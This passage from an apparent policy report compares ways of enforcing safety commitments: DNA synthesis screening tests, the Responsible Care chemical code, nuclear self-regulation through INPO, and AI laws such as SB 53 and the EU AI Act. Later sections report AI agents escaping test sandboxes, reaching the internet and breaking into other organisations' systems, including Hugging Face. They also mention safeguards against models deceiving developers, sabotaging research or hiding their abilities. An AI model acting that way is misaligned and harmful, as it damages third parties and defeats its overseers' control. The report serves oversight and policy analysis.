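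One reason is that the developers had different attitudes to risk. Some tools flag a sequence for human review unless there is good evidence that it is harmless, while others require more evidence of harm before flagging it. Companies also differ in how many flags they want. One may want few because each takes staff time to investigate, while another may accept the extra work to lower the chance of a dangerous sale. Too many flags can also be dangerous, because tired reviewers may approve an order they should have stopped.

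It can also be unclear which sequences screening should flag. Many genes in dangerous organisms do routine work and also occur in harmless ones, and scientists do not know what many of the others do. Control lists often do not specify which of these genes they cover, and public databases contain sequences labeled with the wrong organism. An expert may need several hours to investigate one sequence, so nobody can settle thousands by hand.

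Experts disagree about whether some sequences are dangerous, which limits what any pass mark can show. An auditor can't fairly fail a company for clearing a disputed sequence, but a test without disputed sequences measures only how well companies handle the easy cases. In the prototype, the tools being compared also supplied most of the answers, so if all four had missed the same danger, their shared mistake would have counted as agreement.

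The working group did not intend its test set to serve as certification. When it published the results in 2024, no authority certified sequence screening, and a full certification would also have to cover customer checks, decisions about flagged orders and record-keeping. The working group recommended extending the test to all 39 groups of organisms in the IGSC's database. Each would have four test sets, with DNA and protein sequences from both the controlled species and their uncontrolled relatives, for a total of 156.

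### NIST's tests since 2025

NIST avoided most of the disputed cases by choosing sequences that it considered clearly dangerous or clearly harmless. It tested six screening tools on 999 of them, and four of the tools' developers received the sequences without NIST's classifications. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening*, report that every tool flagged at least 95 percent of the dangerous sequences and classified at least 97 percent of all the sequences correctly. All six tools agreed with NIST on 92 percent of the sequences, and a majority vote of the tools matched NIST's classification every time.

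Joint work on definitions seems to help. An earlier version of one tool caught the dangerous sequences but raised more false alarms than the others. Its accuracy rose to match theirs after its developer aligned its database with theirs. Developers of the tools are among the study's co-authors, but they did not choose the test sequences.

The MIT result is consistent with these high scores. NIST tested whether software recognised sequences whose status was fairly clear, while MIT tested whether companies would stop an order they should have questioned. Software that catches 95 percent of dangerous sequences still misses some, and a company with excellent software can still approve the wrong customer.

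In August 2025, NIST began offering DNA providers a monthly test, which it runs with IBBIS, Secure DNA and the research organisation MITRE. A provider receives 1,000 sequences and labels each one "flag" or "no flag". NIST's partners grade the labels for 200 dangerous and 200 harmless sequences, but not for the other 600. The test gives companies a regular way to measure their screening, which EBRC had found missing seven months earlier. But companies know they are being tested, and they don't have to decide whether to ship an order.

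The White House issued a policy on 5 November 2026 that again calls for government testing. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NIST will red-team screening tools and suppliers instead of relying on self-attestation. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and NIST's work depends on funding, so these tests can't yet show whether screening has improved since 2023.

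In *Protecting DNA Data Storage Biosecurity for an Abiological Application*, a presentation from the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, Diggans (2025) had anticipated that US policy might introduce outside verification "for the first time". By then the IGSC had 40 members in ten countries.

### The problem with naming companies that fail

Public embarrassment is one of the few penalties for breaking a voluntary code, but naming the companies that fail a screening test could help criminals choose where to order dangerous DNA. NIST therefore receives the monthly results without the companies' names. This protects the public, but it also allows a careless provider to do badly every month without losing customers.

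Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, accept this conflict in their 2030 goals for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit. They want 90 percent of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. In MIT's test, about 5 percent of providers did not ship the order, though that is not quite the same measure. They also want more than 80 percent of providers to screen both orders and customers, and they want legitimate researchers to keep cheap and easy access to DNA. Finally, they want policies and disclosures to leave criminals unsure which companies are likely to fill a dangerous order.

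A government agency can partly resolve the conflict by giving each company its results privately and withholding certification until the company improves. But if buyers can look up which suppliers are certified, criminals can use the same list to see which companies are missing. The list would be less useful to criminals if many good suppliers were missing because they had not applied.

### What the two kinds of audit can find

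MIT's test found a failure that no company would have announced. Wang and colleagues' audit of the White House pledges could not have found a similar failure at an AI company, because it relied on what companies published. A DNA company's published policy would not have shown whether it was among the 36 that shipped or the two that did not.

A disclosure audit covers more of a company's practices than a test order, which shows only whether the company stops one shipment on one day, not whether it keeps its records for eight years or knows how to contact the FBI. Disclosure audits can also name every company, and anyone who doubts a score can look up the documents behind it. Readers of screening test results have to trust the testers, who cannot safely publish everything they did.

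## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear power industries

A test order can show whether a DNA company followed its code on one day, but researchers need years of data on both members and non-members to learn whether a code improves its members' behavior. The US chemical industry has such data. Since 1987, all but the smallest plants have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the Environmental Protection Agency, whether or not their owners have signed a code. Nuclear power allows no such comparison because every American operator joined the industry's scheme, but few industries have a better reputation for self-regulation.

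### The code after Bhopal

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed chemical companies in general. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the US industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful firm could not repair its reputation alone.

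The main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted its version of Responsible Care in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of the code by 2000.

The American version had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as emergency planning and waste. It prescribed actions rather than results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company for persistently ignoring the code but never did, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet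 glove, but no iron fist".

The code required members to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 an advocacy group, the Public Interest Research Group, tested compliance by phoning 192 facilities with nine questions about those policies. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question, or about one in ten of all the facilities called. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities could and would give the required information. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found this unsurprising because the peer reviewers did not audit companies or look for violations of the law.

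### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

Adding up pounds of waste would have been misleading, because some chemicals are far more toxic than others. The researchers therefore calculated each facility's emissions as

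E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₂₄₆e₂₄₆

where e is the number of pounds released of each of 246 chemicals and w is its toxicity weight. The weight is 1 divided by the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that requires emergency action. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

They then estimated how much a facility with a given number of employees would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry. They rated a facility's relative performance as poor if it emitted more than this, and as improving if the gap shrank the next year.

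Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but this analysis relied on the few firms that had joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were more confident that the program had not helped than that it had done harm.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have shifted outside pressure onto non-members. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). A trade association could thus have cited a real fall in pollution as proof that its code worked,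 even though its members had done no better than other companies.

A simple comparison of members with non-members can also understate a code's effect, because the firms that join may be the ones that find pollution hardest to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this problem in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* with instrumental variables. They looked for factors that made a plant's owner more likely to be a member but had no direct effect on the plant's own pollution.

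*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, uses Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care adds less to its costs. Dow's membership then also covers its plant in Louisiana, which has faced no local pressure. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants owned by non-members gives a better estimate of the effect of membership itself.

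The published estimate is that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel more than three years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain. The draft, which used fewer plants, found an increase of 7 to 9 percent in pollution per employee in some versions of the analysis and no significant difference in others. The method would also overstate the harm from membership if Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana. Still, neither team of researchers found that the code had reduced pollution.

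### Why poor performers join

King and Lenox explain the result partly by adverse selection, the tendency of a voluntary scheme to attract companies with poor records. These companies gain the most from looking like everyone else. If one of them has an accident, it can tell a court that it followed the industry's accepted practice. Unless the scheme screens its members, outsiders learn little about a company from its membership. A related problem is moral hazard, in which a company puts less effort into safety because membership protects it.

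In 1990, members polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same branch of the industry, and they tended to work in dirtier branches. But large firms, firms that mainly made chemicals and firms with well-known names were also more likely to be members. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, which gave them a respectable reason to belong.

The evidence for adverse selection is weaker than it first appears, because the trade association existed long before the code. Existing members had to adopt Responsible Care or leave, so many of the polluters in the 1990 figures had joined for other reasons. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join afterwards or that clean ones left. The code may have shielded poor performers that were already members without attracting many new ones.

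### Accidents and outside certification

Responsible Care has a better record on accidents. A second study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 percent. The estimate was only 0.66 accidents with propensity score matching, which compares members' plants with non-members' plants that had a similar estimated chance of belonging to a member. Even that reduction would have saved $180 million a year.

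Companies have a stronger motive to prevent accidents than to cut pollution, because an explosion destroys their own plant while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that safety measures are in a facility's own interest. But when they applied a similar model to 1995–2010, they found no significant benefit from membership, either because the effect had faded or because other companies had caught up.

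In 2002 the association decided to replace self-assessment with outside certification. Accredited auditors had to examine each member's headquarters and facilities by the end of 2007, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. King believes that his work with Lenox contributed to the reform. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report crediting their research with a direct role in improving the programme.

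Two studies tested the reform by comparing how members and non-members changed after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents.

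| Study | Plants | Years | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 | 1987–1996 | Membership and pollution | No faster improvement, possibly slower |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 | 1988–2001 | Membership and pollution | 15.9% more pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | Membership and accidents | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer a year per 100 plants |
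| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 | 1996–2010 | Certification and emissions | No discernible effect |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | Certification and accidents | No significant effect |

The auditors may have made so little difference because of what they checked. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, explains that a company had to prove that it had a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, but did not have to reach any particular level of emissions. The code the auditors certified also added little to what companies already had to do by 2002, when laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the activities in Responsible Care, up from 13 percent in 1988.

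### How nuclear operators police one another

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they had learned that one company's mistake could ruin them all. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015), a former head of the institute, recalls 97 cancelled plants, billions of dollars in lost capital and a severe loss of public trust.

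Every company that operates a nuclear power plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since it began. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) and later accounts describe a cycle with five parts:

1. A team of institute staff and engineers from other companies inspects each plant. They judge it by objectives that often go beyond the law. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments of this kind.
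2. The plant's owner receives a written report and a numerical rating. Members must keep the reports confidential and may not use them for commercial advantage.
3. Chief executives have to attend a meeting about the ratings, where those with poorly performing plants must answer for them (Claims Journal (2010)).
4. The industry's mutual insurer, which the operators own together, sells policies only to INPO members. It reads the inspection reports and takes them into account when it sets premiums, as Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains.
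5. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, carries out its own inspections and can revoke a plant's licence.

Together these give INPO much more power than the chemical association had. It can take a dispute to a company's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance hard to get. By 2007 it had never needed to do so. But King and Lenox report that it had twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Trout describes how INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the regulator.

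Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. His remark suggests that the meetings made chief executives pay attention to safety, while signing a chemical company's self-assessment did not necessarily do so.

Confidentiality encourages engineers to be frank, but it requires the public to trust the institute. Companies that depend on one another's reputations may help each other hide problems as well as fix them. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge. According to Trout, other nuclear operators pressed the two companies to settle out of court.

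### The institute or the regulator?

The standard account of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over 100 interviews. Rees described safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident as appalling and judged INPO a surprising success.

INPO's own figures show large improvements. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91 percent and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

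It is much harder to say how much of this was due to the institute. All the operators joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and companies had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns because they can't sell electricity from an idle plant.

Some of the figures are also poor measures of the risk of a disaster. The oil company BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999, but an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US oil spill commission's report, attributes this contrast to BP's focus on everyday injuries at the expense of the equipment and procedures that prevent catastrophes. A drop in emergency shutdowns is therefore better evidence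 that reactors are safe than a drop in workplace injuries.

The institute and the regulator probably needed each other. Visiting engineers could hold a plant to standards above the legal minimum, and the regulator could close a plant whose owner ignored them. Trout also cites the argument that the industry keeps up its efforts because it constantly fears stricter regulation. The oil spill commission, which considered proposing a body modelled on INPO (Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010)), similarly concluded that the offshore drilling industry would not reduce its risks adequately without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone was not enough.

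### What AI companies could copy

Writers on AI often use nuclear safety as a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this work, describes researchers who study domestic safety regulation as quite optimistic that AI can build on proven methods. Whether the methods would work depends on the companies' incentives, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out in a simple model. A company that expects its rival to invest properly in safety with probability p will do the same if

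p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here a is what the company gains if it and its rival both invest, b if only the company invests, c if only the rival invests, and d if neither invests.

Nuclear operators had favourable values for every part of this formula. Inspections raised p by showing each operator that the others were doing their share. Regulation kept b from being very low by limiting competition, so a careful company lost few customers to a careless one. Insurance premiums and the threat of closure reduced c. The value of d was terrible because another accident could have destroyed the whole industry.

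For AI companies, competition is the main obstacle to self-regulation, because a company that slows down for safety may lose its place in the market. Nuclear operators continued to share safety information after deregulation exposed some of them to competition, according to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). But INPO was well established by then, and no electricity company could hope to gain a permanent lead over its rivals by neglecting safety.

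The fear of a shared disaster may also be weaker in AI. Trout argues that a severe accident could turn the public against every developer, as Three Mile Island did in nuclear power. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which also draws lessons from nuclear plants, concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear compared with those of a nuclear accident. Companies may not act on such a danger until an accident happens. From 1975, nuclear operators had to help pay for one another's major accidents, yet they created INPO only after one had happened.

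Only six AI companies signed the 2026 White House accord, and a scheme is easier to run among so few firms. Trout sees the companies' Frontier Model Forum as a possible beginning of an AI version of INPO, though one with "a very long way to go". Competitors would have to trust one another with sensitive information and avoid breaking antitrust law. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer of their own.

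Sanctions are also missing. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates industry self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest of four ways to govern AI. Its worst ratings are for measures that a trusted outsider must verify, and independent auditors could raise those ratings. The 2026 accord provides for outside auditors but does not require anyone to show their findings to rivals, an insurer or a regulator. If the auditors check only that a company has procedures and follows them, they may make as little difference as the certifiers of Responsible Care.

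Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether such a scheme worked. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law required both to report the same kinds of emissions, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI is one of those industries for now, since Wang and colleagues had no comparable figures for companies that had not signed the White House pledges.

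## Laws and outside audits that make pledges enforceable

Governments have begun to turn some of these promises into legal duties. California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union lets companies use a voluntary code as evidence that they obey its AI Act. The US government tells the researchers it funds which suppliers they may buy synthetic DNA from. These approaches work only if someone can check what a company actually does, which is why several proposals for outside audits appeared in 2026.

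### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to its preamble, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but some were not reporting enough to protect the public. The law keeps these frameworks and adds penalties for developers that violate their own.

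Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must:

- publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including its thresholds, the security of its model weights and the risks from models it uses only internally;
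- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the release of a new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

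A company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks these rules, departs from its own framework, or misleads the public about its compliance. Only the state's attorney general can sue. For the smallest company in this group, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

Two of the delays described earlier would now break the rule on timing if the models were large enough to be covered. xAI published its card for Grok 4 six weeks after release, and Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after 22 days. Google might have argued that its "experimental" release was mainly for evaluation, which the law exempts, but that would be hard to defend for a product that was free to everyone.

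SB 53 is much less strict about what a framework contains. A company has to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, but it chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030. A California Assembly analysis lists other provisions removed from the bill, including a maximum penalty of $10 million and protection for contractors who report wrongdoing. Earlier drafts would also have let the attorney general update the law's main definitions. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend updates to the legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes.

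The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on what the company has done in response. These protections could matter more than the fines, because employees can see things a disclosure audit would miss, such as whether managers ignored a failed test.

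### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The agreed version cut these maximums by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, the same percentage cut that California had made.

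| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
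| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. Illinois has passed a similar law, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes both states' requirements as stronger than California's.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

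Six weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken it. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026 and classified it as its first model to reach the High cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. According to The Midas Project, the framework called for safeguards at that threshold against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place.

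OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the report published with the model. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures.

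The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the field in completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI's defence is weaker than it sounds because SB 53 excuses misleading statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. If a court read the framework as The Midas Project does, OpenAI's honest belief in another reading might not help it. If the court agreed with OpenAI, other companies would learn that vague wording helps protect them.

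The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and the complaint has had no publicly known outcome. Only the attorney general can bring the case, so a watchdog that finds a breach can only publish it.

### The attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's SB 53 did not require the company to tell anyone. Under the law, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

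One other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The law excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's account, which says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, is therefore a little too simple. A prosecutor would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

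OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. In August, in the last days of the legislative session, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, and to make developers watch for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This was a notable change for OpenAI, which had not supported the bill until after Newsom signed it. The change also suited OpenAI, since a new duty would bind competitors that had disclosed less. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

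California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

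An OpenAI spokesman objected that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The complaint describes the same dealings as stonewalling and alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts and redacted messages.

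If Bonta wins on the claim that OpenAI misled the public, a safety promise could become enforceable in California whether or not it appears in a framework. The federal equivalent would be a deception case by the Federal Trade Commission. In early October, Duball mentioned reports that the commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

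### Do these laws lead companies to promise less?

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its safety framework but hardly at all for writing a weak one. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a company to leave out any promise it might later want to break. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and don't violate it. A company may also change its framework at any time if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

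Anthropic's response shows how a company can limit its legal exposure. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet that law and other regulations. It kept the RSP as a voluntary policy that could go further than the law or differ from it. The pause pledge that Anthropic withdrew two months later was in the voluntary RSP.

Separating the two documents lets Anthropic keep goals that it is not sure it can reach. If every sentence of the RSP were enforceable, the company would have a reason to delete the more ambitious ones. But the public may mistake the ambitious document for the binding one.

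The separation may also protect Anthropic less than it appears to. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, a definition the RSP fits fairly well. A prosecutor could argue that the company has two frameworks and must comply with both. Even if that argument failed, the law's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk would cover Anthropic's statements about the RSP.

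There is little sign so far that the laws have caused companies to weaken their commitments. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all loosened their frameworks before Newsom signed SB 53, and Anthropic attributed its own change mainly to competition. But the laws do give companies an incentive to promise less, and developers' lawyers will have noticed it after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Europe's code of practice

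The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on AI developers but lets them choose how to prove that they comply. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate the models, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Companies that follow the code can use it as evidence of compliance, while those that do not sign have to show the European Commission in some other way that they comply.

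Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act. A company that refuses still has the same legal duties but loses the easiest way to show that it has met them, so the code gives companies a stronger reason to sign than anything in the Seoul pledge did.

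The code also defines serious incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody is hurt.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine the developer. Its first targets are likely to be OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October on the Commission's inquiry into both companies, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that,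 as of 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The Act may not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers raised this objection as soon as the inquiry became public. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

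OpenAI's position may be the weaker of the two on this point. It says the attack on Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that Sol was no longer pre-release. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in Europe, it would have trouble presenting the whole episode as research on an unreleased model. But if the exemption does cover the escapes, the Act has much the same gap as SB 53 in the period when a model has the fewest safeguards.

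### Making funding depend on screened DNA

The US government has never required all gene synthesis companies to screen their orders. The White House's April 2024 framework put the duty on buyers instead. Starting on 26 April 2025, researchers with federal funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that attested to screening.

Nine days after that date, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research that told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order asked for "verifiable" screening. Under the order, an institution that broke the rules could lose its current grants and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years, a much greater threat to a university than a $1 million fine.

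The replacement was due in early August 2025, but the White House did not issue it until 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. In the meantime, suppliers and universities had only the old framework, which the government had disowned. The 2026 policy, with its NIST tests and certified suppliers, is an improvement, but it will not take full effect until October 2027, three and a half years after the first framework.

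A condition on funding also does not cover private companies or hobbyists who take no federal money, and they can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. NTI raised this limit in the headline of its commentary on the policy, "What about everyone else?" The policy helps with this only indirectly. Suppliers that want to sell to universities have to build a proper screening system, and most would probably use it for all their orders, since running two systems would be a nuisance. Suppliers that already do without academic customers have no such incentive to screen.

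Closing the gap requires a law that binds gene synthesis providers. In early 2026, US Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would direct the Department of Commerce to write rules requiring providers to screen. Congress had not passed such a requirement when NTI asked its question in November. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024.

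There is less disagreement about these mandates than about AI rules, because the companies that already screen want their competitors to bear the same cost. But a law that requires screening must define which sequences to catch, and experts don't agree on many of them, as the development of the shared test set showed.

### What an outside audit would examine

A legal duty to follow a framework is hard to enforce without evidence of whether a company has followed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for gathering that evidence in AI. It proposes giving independent experts access to confidential material, including model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. These auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices are good enough, measured against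 its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit can justify:

- AAL-1 is the best that anyone does now. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly judge a particular system. The researchers recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information and covers the company as a whole. The leading developers should aim for it soon.
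- AAL-3 takes still less on trust, but nobody can yet carry out such an audit.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is also out of reach for now.

Until AAL-4 becomes possible, even a clean second-level audit report will mean that the auditors found no serious problem in what they saw. A company determined to hide something might still succeed.

Two parts of the plan look better after the events of 2026 than they did in January. Brundage and his co-authors insisted that auditors examine models a company uses only internally, since a model can cause harm without being released. Six months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Under the plan, every audit would also list its assumptions and lapse automatically if one of them failed. OpenAI's safety case assumed that a model could not reach the internet, and it collapsed on 20 September when the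 model did, though an annual certificate issued the day before would still have looked valid.

The yearly outside review in Anthropic's policy is narrower than even AAL-1 in one respect, because the reviewers do not judge whether the company's procedures work. The 2025 version of the policy did not require Anthropic to publish the result, though some of its outside reviews have been public. In October 2025, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the company's reasoning, which gave readers more information than a statement that the company had passed.

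### Who sets the auditors' standards?

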